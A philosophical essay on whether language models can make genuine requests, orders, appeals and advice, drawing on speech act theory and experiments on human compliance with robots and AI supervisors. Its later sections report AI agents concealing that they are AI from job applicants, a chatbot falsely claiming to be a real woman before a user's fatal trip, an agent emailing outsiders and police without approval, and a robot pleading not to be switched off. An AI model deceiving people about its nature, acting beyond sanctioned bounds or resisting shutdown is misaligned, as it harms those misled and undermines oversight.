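# Can a Language Model Make Genuine Requests, Appeals and Orders, and Must It Have Intentions to Do So?

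## What requests, appeals, orders and advice are, and how a language model produces them

A request proposes an action for someone else to do and leaves that person free to refuse. Philosophers of language group requests with orders, pleas and advice as directives. For most of history, every directive came from a human being or from something that passed on a human decision, such as a traffic light or a printed form. People now also get messages from language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text they receive. Some of these messages read as requests for documents, shift assignments, pleas for patience or recommendations of a doctor. Philosophers disagree about whether such messages are requests and orders in the full sense. Many hold that a request needs an intention behind it, and many doubt that a language model has any.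 The disagreement draws on speech act theory, the study of what people do in saying things, which the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin founded in the 1950s.

A shop worker's phone shows the message "Please open the shop at nine tomorrow." A human manager may have typed it. A roster program may have sent it, by looking up the next day's first shift every evening and putting the hour into a fixed template. A language-model agent may have written it, if the owner has put one in charge of the shop, as happened at a real shop called Andon Market. Such an agent is a language model with tools, such as email, that let it pursue a task over many steps. Or a phone in somebody's coat pocket may have registered random keystrokes that happened to spell the sentence, which is possible but extremely unlikely. The message looks the same in all four cases, and a worker who doesn't know who or what sent it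 will probably set an alarm.

### Saying something, and what is done in saying it

Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), distinguished three layers in an utterance. The locutionary act is uttering a sentence with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering it, such as asking, ordering, promising or warning. This layer is now usually called the "speech act". The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by uttering it, such as fear or compliance. Harris and McKinney, in *Speech-Act Theory*, illustrate the layers with the sentence "You can't park your car there." The speaker might be describing the local bylaws, issuing a command, joking or acting in a play. A command may also annoy the driver and get the car moved.

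In the manager's message, the locutionary act is writing a sentence about this worker, this shop and nine o'clock. The illocutionary act is a request, or perhaps an order. The effects might include the worker setting an alarm for eight, grumbling, and opening the door at nine.

*Speech Acts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a test for distinguishing a speech act from its effects. A speaker can urge someone to shut the door by saying "I hereby urge you to shut the door," but nobody can persuade anyone just by saying "I hereby persuade you." The distinction matters for machines because effects are easier to observe than speech acts. All four shop messages, including the random keystrokes, can get the door opened at nine, so we can't tell whether anyone made a request by checking whether the door is open.

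Using the right words is not enough either. A person who mutters "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep has promised nothing, even though the sentence is a normal way to make a promise in English. The random keystrokes are an even clearer case, because they had no speaker at all.

Austin also sorted the ways speech acts go wrong into misfires and abuses. An attempt misfires when the act does not happen at all. For example, a passer-by who declares a ship the *Noam Chomsky* does not name it, because they lack the authority to do so. In an abuse, the act happens but falls short of a standard for acts of its kind, as when someone makes an insincere promise to come to lunch with no intention of coming.

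One source of misfires is a lack of uptake, the hearer's recognition of an utterance as the act it is. Some acts clearly need something from the hearer, as a bet needs the other person to accept it. It is less clear whether requests need uptake. Suppose the worker's phone has died and she never sees the manager's message. One can say that he tried to ask her and failed, or that he asked and the request never reached her. Kim (2025), in *How to Guide with Words*, a doctoral thesis on moral advice, favours a view like the second, on which the speaker's intention determines which act an utterance is, and the hearer's recognition is part of a further success, communication.

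Kukla (2014), in *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice*, argued that uptake can change which act a speaker performs, as well as complete it. A woman may use the standard conventions for a speech act and be entitled to perform it, yet her utterance may have a different and weaker force than a man's would have had, because of how her hearers receive it. One example would be a shop manager whose staff hear her every instruction as a plea for a favour. If hearers can change the force of human speech, they might also give a machine's message a force that nothing in the machine supplies, or take its force away. This largely depends on whether hearers change the act itself or only misunderstand it. On Kim's view, they could only misunderstand it, because the speaker's intention would determine which act it was.

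These disputes rest on a more general one about what makes an utterance a request. Harris and McKinney describe three families of answers. Austin thought that speech acts are conventional procedures, like christening a ship, and that a speaker performs one by meeting the conditions the convention sets. Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson instead explained speech acts by the speaker's open intention to affect the hearer's mind. Philosophers who follow Wilfrid Sellars explain them by norms, holding that the rules governing an utterance and the commitments it brings make it the act it is.

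Someone who thinks that requests depend on convention could count the agent's message as a request if the shop has a settled practice of assigning shifts by text message, but someone who thinks they depend on intention has to examine the model's internal workings. Defenders of the intention view grant that marrying and christening depend on conventions. They argue, however, that people can ask for things with gestures, hints and fresh metaphors for which no convention exists, and that children could hardly learn the conventions of a language unless they could already communicate without them.

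### Telling requests, orders, appeals and advice apart

The most widely used account of the differences comes from John Searle, a student of Austin's. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), Searle splits a speech act into a force F and a content p, written F(p). The same content, that the worker opens the shop at nine, can have the force of a prediction, a question or an order. Searle says directives have a world-to-word direction of fit, which he explains with a story from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list his wife gave him while a detective follows and writes down everything he takes. If both lists say bacon but the man has bought pork chops, the detective can correct his error by changing the word on his list. The shopper can't correct his that way, because his purchases were supposed to fit the list. A staff roster works like the wife's list, and a timesheet works like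 the detective's.

For Searle, all directives are attempts by the speaker to get the hearer to do something. They range from very modest, as in an invitation, to fierce, as when someone insists, but they all express a want or wish that the hearer do it. Searle therefore uses the single formula ! ↑ W (H does A) for requesting, ordering, begging and pleading. The exclamation mark stands for the attempt, the arrow for the direction of fit, W for the want, and the bracket for the content, that hearer H does some future action A. A request and a command have the same point but differ in other ways.

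Searle had set out the finer conditions in an earlier book, *Speech Acts* (1969), which Rossi, Floyd and Enfield, who study how people get others to do things, treat as a landmark. There are four kinds, which the table gives in simplified form. The content condition restricts what the utterance can be about. Preparatory conditions specify what must be true beforehand. The sincerity condition names the state of mind the speaker expresses, and the essential condition states what the utterance counts as.

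| | Content | Preparatory | Sincerity | Essential: the utterance counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A future act of the hearer | The hearer is able to do it; it is not obvious that the hearer would do it anyway | The speaker wants it done | An attempt to get the hearer to do it |
| Appeal | A future act of the hearer | As for a request; the hearer also has some sympathy, loyalty or conscience to call on | The speaker wants it done, often badly | An attempt to get the hearer to do it out of sympathy, loyalty or conscience |
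| Order | A future act of the hearer | The hearer is able to do it; the speaker has authority over the hearer | The speaker wants it done | An attempt to get the hearer to do it in virtue of that authority |
| Advice | A future act of the hearer | The speaker has some reason to think the act will benefit the hearer; it is not obvious that the hearer would do it anyway | The speaker believes the act will benefit the hearer | An undertaking that the act is in the hearer's best interest |

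The row for appeals extends Searle's scheme. He groups pleading and entreating with requesting. In a later version developed with Daniel Vanderveken, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imploring differs from requesting only in the strength of the desire it expresses. This leaves out the role of sympathy in pleas. "Please open tomorrow, I have nobody else and my son is ill" relies on the worker's sympathy in a way that the plain message does not, and sympathy for the sender seems out of place if the sender is a machine.

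Here "appeal" means a plea, but the word also has a wider use. In *Sprachtheorie* (1934), the psychologist Karl Bühler held that any utterance expresses the speaker, represents the world and steers the hearer, and he called the last of these functions *Appell*. In his sense, even a remark about the weather can count as an appeal if it sends someone to fetch an umbrella.

The grammar of a message is weak evidence of whether it is a request, an appeal, an order or advice. "Please" is a good sign that a message is a directive, since "Can you pass the salt, please?" cannot be only a question about someone's abilities. But it does not distinguish requests from orders. Searle remarks that if a general asks a private to clean up the room, that is in all likelihood an order, but if the private asks the general, it cannot be one. A speaker can also have the power to give orders without holding a position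 in an institution. On Searle's account, having a gun enables an armed robber to order people to raise their hands.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an order more narrowly, as something a speaker issues in the capacity of a person with authority. Langton (2015), in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, describes three ways a speaker can come to have authority. Some speakers have it beforehand, as the shop manager does. Others acquire it by acting as if they already had it. When a group can't decide where to eat and one person starts picking the restaurant and telling someone to find two cabs, she becomes the leader if nobody objects. Speakers can also borrow authority from elsewhere, as when a castaway directs fellow survivors by reciting from a remembered survivors' manual. All three routes seem open to the agent in the shop. The owner may have told the staff to follow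 its instructions, the staff may simply have started following them, or the message may cite the roster and rely on the roster's authority, much as the fixed roster program does every evening. But Langton's examples all have a human speaker, and it would take a further argument to show that a thing without intentions could acquire authority by presupposing that it has it.

Kukla and Mark Lance have written together about what they call second-person calls, utterances that one party addresses to another and that call for a response. They focus more on what changes between the two parties. An order obliges the hearer to comply, while a request leaves the hearer free to decline. A worker who complies with a request has therefore done the manager a favour and earned some thanks. An invitation can also be declined, but the guest is usually the one who says thank you. These distinctions raise a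 difficulty for the agent that does not show up in Searle's table. If asking a favour makes the asker owe the hearer something, a real request needs someone who can owe it, and it is hard to say who that is when the agent sends the message, though the owner is one candidate.

### Insincere requests, and why advice is different

Suppose the manager does not want the shop open at nine, but expects the worker to oversleep and wants a pretext for dismissing her. His message is still a request or an order. Searle explains this by distinguishing having a desire from expressing one. A speaker who asks for something expresses a desire that the hearer do it, whether or not the speaker has that desire. The evidence is that "Please open the shop at nine, though I don't want you to" sounds absurd, which it would not if asking left open whether the speaker wanted the thing done. In Austin's terms, the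 manager's message is an abuse rather than a misfire.

The insincere manager makes a request even though he does not want the shop open. A language model's lack of desires therefore does not by itself prevent it from making requests. Anyone who argues that a model cannot make requests has to identify something else that the manager has and the model lacks, and the obvious candidate is an intention to be taken as asking.

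The essential condition causes more trouble than the sincerity condition. It defines a request as an attempt to get someone to act, so it is unclear whether a person who hopes to fail can make one. Kim discusses a case by the philosopher Mikhail Kissine in which a boss orders her secretary to type a letter. She needs the letter, but she expects the secretary to ignore the order, as he usually does, and means to fire him for it. Kissine concludes that a directive can be real without any intention that the hearer comply. Kim disagrees and holds that a directive needs an intention to produce some effect of the relevant kind. Kim thinks a furniture manual would hardly be a set of instructions if its writers had no intention that readers follow it, and a warning would hardly be a warning if the person giving it had no intention to deter.

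Kissine's story seems the stronger evidence about orders. The boss can fire the secretary for disobedience only if there was an order to disobey, so "attempt" in Searle's condition has to cover what the boss did. It could do so if "counts as" means that the utterance has the standing of an attempt whatever the speaker privately hopes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a type of speech act can have a characteristic aim that a particular speaker lacks, much as wings have the function of aiding flight even on birds that cannot fly. Still, the boss intends to issue an order. Her case shows that a speaker can give an order without aiming at compliance, but it leaves open whether a speaker could give one without any intentions.

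Searle also considered a dog that asks to go outside, as an example of a speech act that might not depend on rules of language. The dog wants to go out but has no words for it, whereas a language model can write a request, perhaps without wanting anything.

Advice is harder to classify as a directive. In *Speech Acts* Searle denied that it is a kind of request, saying that advising is not trying to get someone to do something in the way that requesting is; it is more like telling people what is best for them. Accordingly, the essential condition for advice in the table refers to the hearer's interest but not to an attempt to get the hearer to act. By 1975 Searle had put "advise" on his list of directive verbs, though he said that grammatically it behaves like a directive only "in one of its senses". The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because ordinary English counts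 both statements and directives as advice. "Your delivery comes at a quarter past nine, and it would be easier for you if you were already open" gives the worker a fact that bears on her interests, while "Open at nine, you'll save yourself trouble" has the form of a directive and puts an action forward.

Kim keeps advice among the directives but divides them into two kinds. Speaker-first directives, such as orders and demands, typically serve the speaker's interests or goals. The speaker need not give reasons, and a hearer who refuses can be blamed. Hearer-first directives, such as advice, warnings and recommendations, are for the hearer's sake. The speaker should have reasons ready if asked, and a hearer who refuses may disappoint the speaker but has done nothing wrong. A rough test is to add "take it or leave it," which sounds natural after advice but makes no sense after an order. Kim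 admits that the test is fallible, because in a threatening tone the phrase becomes an ultimatum. Requests can be of either kind, depending on what the speaker asks for and the speaker's standing to ask for it.

The division needs one adjustment for institutions. An officer who orders a private to clean the latrines has no personal stake in clean latrines, and Kim treats the interest behind the order as belonging to the officer's role. The agent in the shop might have interests in that thin sense, since its job has goals even if the model has no desires. Hearer-first speech can also hide the speaker's own interest. Someone may propose himself as chairperson "because it will be beneficial for everyone" when he wants the power. Advice from a chatbot raises the same suspicion if its maker profits when the user takes the advice, and theories of manipulation are attempts to specify when such suspicion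 is justified.

### How a language model comes to write "please open the shop"

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains how these models work. A model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments; GPT-4's software splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Training starts with a network whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, have random values. The network receives a stretch of text from a huge collection of books, articles, websites and computer code, and predicts the next token. At first it does no better than chance. After each prediction, the training software compares the guess with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over billions of steps.

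What comes out of the network at each point is a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i, given the text so far) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

To write a sentence, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The word "nine" appears in the shop message because the network gives it a high probability based on the preceding text, which may include the opening hours and the roster. The model learned from text containing a great many human requests and orders, along with the occasions for them and the replies they got. This helps explain why it can produce a request or order that fits the situation.

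A model trained only to predict text has no leaning towards text that is true, useful or inoffensive. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further with rewards for some kinds of output over others. In the method that Millière and Buckner describe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people first rank several responses to the same prompt by criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The developers then train a separate reward model to predict those rankings as a numerical score, and adjust the language model so that its responses tend to score well. Developers have since added training on tasks whose success a program can check, such as getting a piece of code to run. After fine-tuning, the sentences a model is likely to produce depend on what earned reward as well as on how text on the internet tends to continue.

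To turn such a model into an agent, developers surround it with ordinary software. The software gives the model a text that describes its job, lists the tools it may use, and contains the information needed for the job, which here might include the roster, the stock list and the last week's messages. The model continues the text. If the continuation contains an instruction in an agreed format, such as to send a certain message to a certain number, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Current models often write out several steps of reasoning before they act. For example, the model may write that nobody is down for the morning shift and that this worker is free just before it writes "Please open the shop at nine tomorrow."

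Somebody wrote the roster program's template and decided to send it every evening, so the message is that person's. Nobody chose the words of the agent's message, and quite possibly nobody decided that this worker should get one. The owner only set a task, and the developers only shaped how the agent generally tends to act. It is therefore hard to treat the agent as a mere instrument.

Millière and Buckner use the name "Redescription Fallacy" for inferring that a system lacks some capacity merely because its workings can be described in simpler terms. Arguing that a program cannot ask anyone for anything because it only predicts tokens is an example. By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. Millière and Buckner do not conclude that language models have such capacities. Good performance is not enough to show that, because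 a system might give apt answers by something close to looking them up, so they want evidence about what goes on inside trained models. We therefore cannot decide whether the shop message is a real request just from the fact that the model predicts the next word, or from the fact that it wrote exactly what a manager would write.

### What "genuine" can mean

People who ask whether a language model can make a genuine request may want to know whether hearers take the message as real, which psychologists can measure in experiments. They may instead be asking whether the message is a real directive, a speech act of the kind that Austin and Searle described, or whether it gives the hearer a new reason to act.

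A message can be genuine in one of these ways and not in another. The worker who sets her alarm because of the random keystrokes has mistaken them for a directive. If she deletes the manager's message as spam, she has failed to recognize a real one.

A real directive can also fail to give a reason. Langton discusses the example of a master who orders a slave to go and pick up wood. The order is real, and under the rules of slavery the slave is now supposed to obey it, but Langton says that surely the slave is not really obliged to. The link between a request and an obligation is weaker still. Searle considered the suggestion that a request obliges its hearer, but could not make it work. *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests* sets a more modest standard for any account of requests: they can create new, legitimate reasons that are in some sense at the hearer's discretion. A worker who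 gets the manager's message on her day off has some reason to open the shop because he asked, but she may still decline.

An agent's message can also give someone a reason to act without being a directive. Suppose the owner has told the staff to work whatever hours the agent posts, and the agent posts a nine o'clock start. The worker then has a reason to arrive by nine even if nothing the agent writes is a request or an order, much as she would if the hours came from a printed timetable.

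## Do people follow requests and orders from machines?

In experiments going back to 2013, many people have done what a machine asked or told them to, though often less readily than for a person. The early experiments used robots controlled by a hidden person. Later ones gave people AI supervisors, or advice written by a language model. By 2026, AI agents were also giving instructions to human staff in a shop and a café.

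Compliance alone does not show that people take such messages for real requests. Suppose the shop worker gets the agent's message and opens at nine. She may have thought the manager typed it. She may have known that software wrote it, but trusted the owner who put the software in charge. She may have checked the roster, seen that nobody else was free, and decided that opening made sense regardless of who was asking. Or she may have responded to the agent itself, feeling that it would be rude or insubordinate to ignore it. She treats the machine as something that can make requests of her only in the last case. In the others, she is following a person, an institution or her own judgement. An experiment's value depends on which of these explanations it can tell apart.

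### Orders from a robot

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment to test whether people would obey a robot that told them to carry on with a tedious task. They modelled it on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter pressed people to give a stranger electric shocks, but they used boredom instead of shocks. Participants at the University of Manitoba renamed image files from .jpg to .png for up to 80 minutes. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they felt they had given enough data. Half the participants had a human experimenter in the room, a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The other half had a Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot with a childlike voice, which the researchers introduced as having advanced artificial intelligence.

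Two of the researchers describe the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). A participant who tried to stop first heard "Please continue. We need more data." If the participant insisted, the prods became more demanding, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." The first prod is a request with a reason. The last is closer to an order and invokes the experiment's authority, much as Langton's castaway relied on the authority of the survivors' manual.

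With the human experimenter, 86% of participants kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% with the robot. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises. Some said afterwards that they had thought it might be broken, but they had kept renaming files anyway.

The gap of forty points shows that the sender mattered, since the task and the prods were the same for both groups. It does not show how much of the gap came from the robot being a machine, because the robot was also small and had a child's voice, while the human was a grown man in a lab coat. The 46% is harder to interpret. Participants knew that the university had put the robot in charge, and they may have stayed because they thought the researchers wanted them to. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers' suggestion that participants may have shifted the authority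 from the robot onto a human. The arguing and haggling suggest that many people responded to the robot, at least in part, as a party to a conversation. A third group who read the same prods on a screen would have helped.

A person in the next room was running the robot with a mixture of prepared and improvised replies, a setup researchers call "Wizard of Oz". The participants did not know this, so the results still show how people react to what they take to be a machine. But because a human chose when to tell the participants to continue, the experiment cannot help decide whether a machine's own messages are orders.

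In a follow-up series, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, compared the robot with a human, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. About half the participants again continued under a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or apparent autonomy, and suggested that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has. If people obeyed because they thought the robot had a will of its own, we would expect them to obey an autonomous-looking robot more than a remote-controlled one. The result therefore gives some support to the idea that people were responding to the robot's role, though failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than showing that there is none.

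Giving a robot a powerful role does not always make it more persuasive. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes an experiment with Pepper, another humanoid robot. Pepper was less persuasive as an authority that handed out financial rewards and penalties than as a peer of the participant. One of the researchers, Saunderson, suggested that people may not see a robot as a legitimate authority because they have no relationship or shared identity with it. Participants may also have felt threatened. People may not accept that a robot is entitled to tell them what to do, even when it has power over them because it controls the money. The robot in the Manitoba experiment could appeal to the needs of a study that the participants had agreed to join. *Authoritative Robots* points out that researchers often give robots authority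 in this way, by assigning them a role or associating them with a human authority figure. Participants in such experiments are therefore probably obeying the researchers to some extent, as well as the robot.

### A robot that begs

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested an appeal to sympathy at the University of Duisburg-Essen. They analysed data from 85 participants, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot was chatty with some participants, claiming to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and businesslike with others. At the end, a voice over a loudspeaker said that saving the data would take some time and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the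 robot."

The robot then cried out "Please do not switch me off!" to 43 participants and said it was scared, and 13 of them left it on. When the robot stayed silent, only one of 42 left it on. Among those who tried to switch it off, people who had heard the plea waited about 10 seconds on average, compared with fewer than 5 for the rest. After the plea, people waited about 14 seconds if the robot had been businesslike and 6 if it had been chatty. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they suggest that the sudden emotion clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot.

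This is better evidence than the file-renaming experiment that people respond to the machine itself. The university had just told the participants that they could turn the robot off, so trust in the institution gave them no reason to leave it on. They also could not have mistaken the robot for a person. One woman said she left it on "because Nao said he does not want to be switched off." Another felt sorry for it. But others were curious whether it would keep talking to them, or worried about doing something wrong with an unfamiliar device, so we cannot say that all 13 gave in to its plea.

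The participants also disagreed about whether the loudspeaker's sentence about switching off was a request. On a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), they rated it 2.9 on average, with a wide spread. So some of the 30 people who switched off the pleading robot probably thought a human had asked them to. If so, they faced two conflicting requests and followed the human's.

A robot's distress seems to influence people much less than pressure from a human to ignore it. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, who repeated one of Milgram's studies with a robot as the student receiving the shocks. Every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts, even though they showed compassion for the robot and were visibly uncomfortable.

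The usual explanation for such reactions is the "media equation" theory of Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to anything that gives off enough social cues, such as speech. Human brains developed in a world where only humans talked, so a few of these cues are enough to trigger a social response. On this theory, someone can know that a robot feels no fear and still hesitate to switch it off. The reactions of the 13 participants would then show that a machine's plea can have the effect of a real one, but not that the participants believed it was real. The theory may not apply equally to everyone. Among participants with strongly negative attitudes towards robots, the plea made no detectable difference to how long they waited.

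### Directions in an emergency

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which sympathy played no obvious part. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers, most of them college students, to a conference room. For some of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

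All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers in all and tested other kinds of robot failure. Participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they also considered whether the volunteers knew they were in no real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

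The volunteers may also have treated the robot as a sign. People in a smoky corridor follow a lit arrow without supposing that it wants them to go anywhere, and a robot that points is much like an arrow. The experiment varied how well the robot had performed earlier but did not compare it with a human guide or an ordinary sign, so it cannot separate trust in the building's safety equipment from a response to the robot. The results do make it less likely that the volunteers carefully judged whether the directions were sound. If they had, more of those who had watched the robot drive in circles should have gone back the way they came.

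### AI supervisors and AI advisers

Studies of AI supervisors come closer to the agent in the shop, since they compare a human boss with an artificial one. In *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions from human than AI supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) ran four experiments with 1,701 participants in total and consistently found that people followed unethical instructions less when the supervisor was an AI. The result also held in the fourth experiment, which used financial incentives. Age and a general tendency to comply without dissent both made a difference.

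Their first experiment also pointed to a reason, which is that people saw less of a mind in the AI supervisor. To test this, the researchers varied how much mind the supervisor seemed to have, comparing two AI supervisors in the second experiment and two human ones in the third. This makes the studies more informative than just comparing humans with machines, which differ in many other ways.

Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people were less inclined to follow moral advice from an AI supervisor than from a human one. They attributed this to people worrying less about how an AI would judge them. Compliance was higher when the AI seemed more humanlike, and among people who tend to see human traits in things. Since people also resist unethical orders more when they come from an AI, AI supervisors seem to have less influence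 whether they recommend something good or bad. Conscience may therefore not explain the resistance to unethical orders.

Both pairs of findings suggest that people follow a human supervisor's instructions partly because the supervisor is a person. A worker who ignores her manager has to face what the manager thinks of her. If she believes that an agent has no opinion of her, she has less reason to worry about ignoring it. In this way ordinary people behave a little like philosophers who tie requests and orders to the speaker's mind, because an instruction moves them less when they see less of a mind behind it. Experiments on compliance cannot settle whether they are right to make that connection.

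A study of advice from an actual language model found a different result. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked participants to roll a die in private and report the number, and paid them more for higher numbers. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports should average 3.5 over many people. Before reporting, most participants read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. The researchers paid people to write some of the advice and generated the rest with GPT-J, an open-source language model with 6 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on the human advice. The analysis covered 1,817 participants.

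The table gives the average reports of participants who did not know whether a human or the model had written their advice.

| Advice | Written by GPT-J | Written by a human |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging honesty | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Encouraging dishonesty | 4.59 | 4.58 |

Participants who read no advice reported 3.98 on average, so they were already lying a little. Dishonest advice increased lying, and it made no difference who had written it. When asked to guess the source of the advice, 401 of 803 participants were correct, which is no better than chance.

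The researchers told other participants that the text came from an algorithm that predicts the next word, "similar to predictive text on smartphones." After dishonest advice from the model, these people reported 4.61 on average, almost the same as those who did not know the source. The researchers could therefore test directly whether people comply because they think the sender is human, and they found no sign of it. Trust in the institution cannot explain why honest and dishonest advice had different effects either, since the same experimenters delivered both.

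That leaves the content of the advice, though people do not seem to have weighed it very impartially. Honest advice did not lower the reports, as it should have if people had simply deferred to the adviser. They followed advice when it would earn them more money. Those who read dishonest advice also rated over-reporting as more justifiable (41 out of 100) than those who read honest advice (28), and again the source made no detectable difference. The advice seems to have served as an excuse, which a text can provide whether or not anyone meant it.

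The model performed as well as the humans partly because of how the texts were selected. Independent coders removed incoherent or unclear advice, and the researchers drew twenty texts of each kind from the rest. GPT-J is also tiny and primitive compared with the models of 2026. Neither point weakens the finding that knowing the source made no difference, since people in both groups read texts from the same pool.

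Xu and colleagues found that people complied less with an AI than with a human even when it gave advice, at least when the adviser was also a supervisor. This is evidence against a simple split in which machines advise as well as humans but are worse at giving orders. Such a split would make sense, because it matters a great deal who gives an order, whereas a hearer can assess advice by asking whether the recommended action is a good idea. But the presence of a boss may matter more than whether the message is an order or advice, and someone rolling a die alone has no boss to disappoint.

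### A shop and a café run by agents

Andon Labs, a safety startup, has put AI agents in charge of real businesses. It rented premises in San Francisco for three years and asked an agent called Luna to set up a profitable shop there, with a budget of $100,000, a company card and a connection to the internet. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist. Luna runs the shop, Andon Market, through security cameras, email and a phone line. The same article says Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, says only that it uses Claude models.

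Luna posted job advertisements on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. The people it selected receive packages and stock the shelves. They get their directions through Slack, a workplace messaging service, according to Particle News' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment*. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in, which is almost exactly the kind of message the worker in the example receives.

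One worker turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but the lateness continued. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The press reported the dismissal in August 2026. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

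For months, the agent's warnings had little visible effect on whether the worker arrived on time. This fits the finding that AI supervisors have less influence than human ones, but it is very weak evidence for it. Some people are also late for human managers, and a human manager who forgot the attendance policy might have had the same trouble.

In the dismissal, the people at Andon Labs acted on a machine's recommendation, which they had requested and reviewed. Petersson said they would have intervened if the decision had been illegal or unethical. They apparently went along with Luna because they judged the recommendation sound. The shop workers' reasons are less clear. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so a worker who follows Luna's directions may simply be doing what her employer expects. To tell whether the workers are following Luna or the lab, one would need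 to know what they do when Luna's directions conflict with the lab's.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm shows in more detail how staff respond to an agent they think is wrong. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the café's lead agent, Mona, advertised for a barista, screened résumés, held phone interviews and made offers. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's account of how Mona then ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later set up a "Hall of Shame," a shelf where customers could see the strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins.

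These workers compared the agent's suggestions with what they knew about ovens and eggs instead of following them blindly. In the Georgia Tech experiment, people did follow a robot with a poor record, but they did not know the building and had only moments to decide. Baristas have time to think, and they know the kitchen better than the agent does.

Mona also wrote to people outside the café. When it made a mistake in an order, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. It applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch it had generated, though it had never seen the street, and the police sent the application back for revision. Willison objects that such messages take up the time of people who never agreed to be part of an experiment, and argues that a human should approve any action that affects others. His objection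 applies whether or not the emails are real requests, because reading them takes up a supplier's time even if the supplier refuses to change the order.

### Taking the machine for a person

None of the robots in the experiments could have passed for a human, but a text message or a voice on the phone can. Luna sometimes did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It wrote that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing," because mentioning it would confuse candidates and put off good ones. An applicant could therefore agree to an interview in the mistaken belief that a human manager had invited her.

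In August 2025, Reuters reported a case in which such a belief led to a man's death. The 76-year-old from New Jersey, cognitively impaired since a stroke, had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie." The chat carried a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. He set out to meet it, fell on the way, and died of his injuries a few days later.

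The man had been invited to meet someone, so his journey made sense only if somebody was waiting at the address. In the die-rolling experiment, however, knowing that a machine had written the advice made no difference, because advice from a person or a machine served equally well as an excuse. How much it matters that people know they are dealing with a machine therefore depends on what the machine asks them to do. A notice at the top of a chat does not guarantee that they know.

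## Does a request need an intention behind it?

One short argument, if it is sound, shows that language models cannot ask anyone for anything:

1. A directive requires a communicative intention.
2. Language models have no communicative intentions.
3. Therefore, language models issue no directives.

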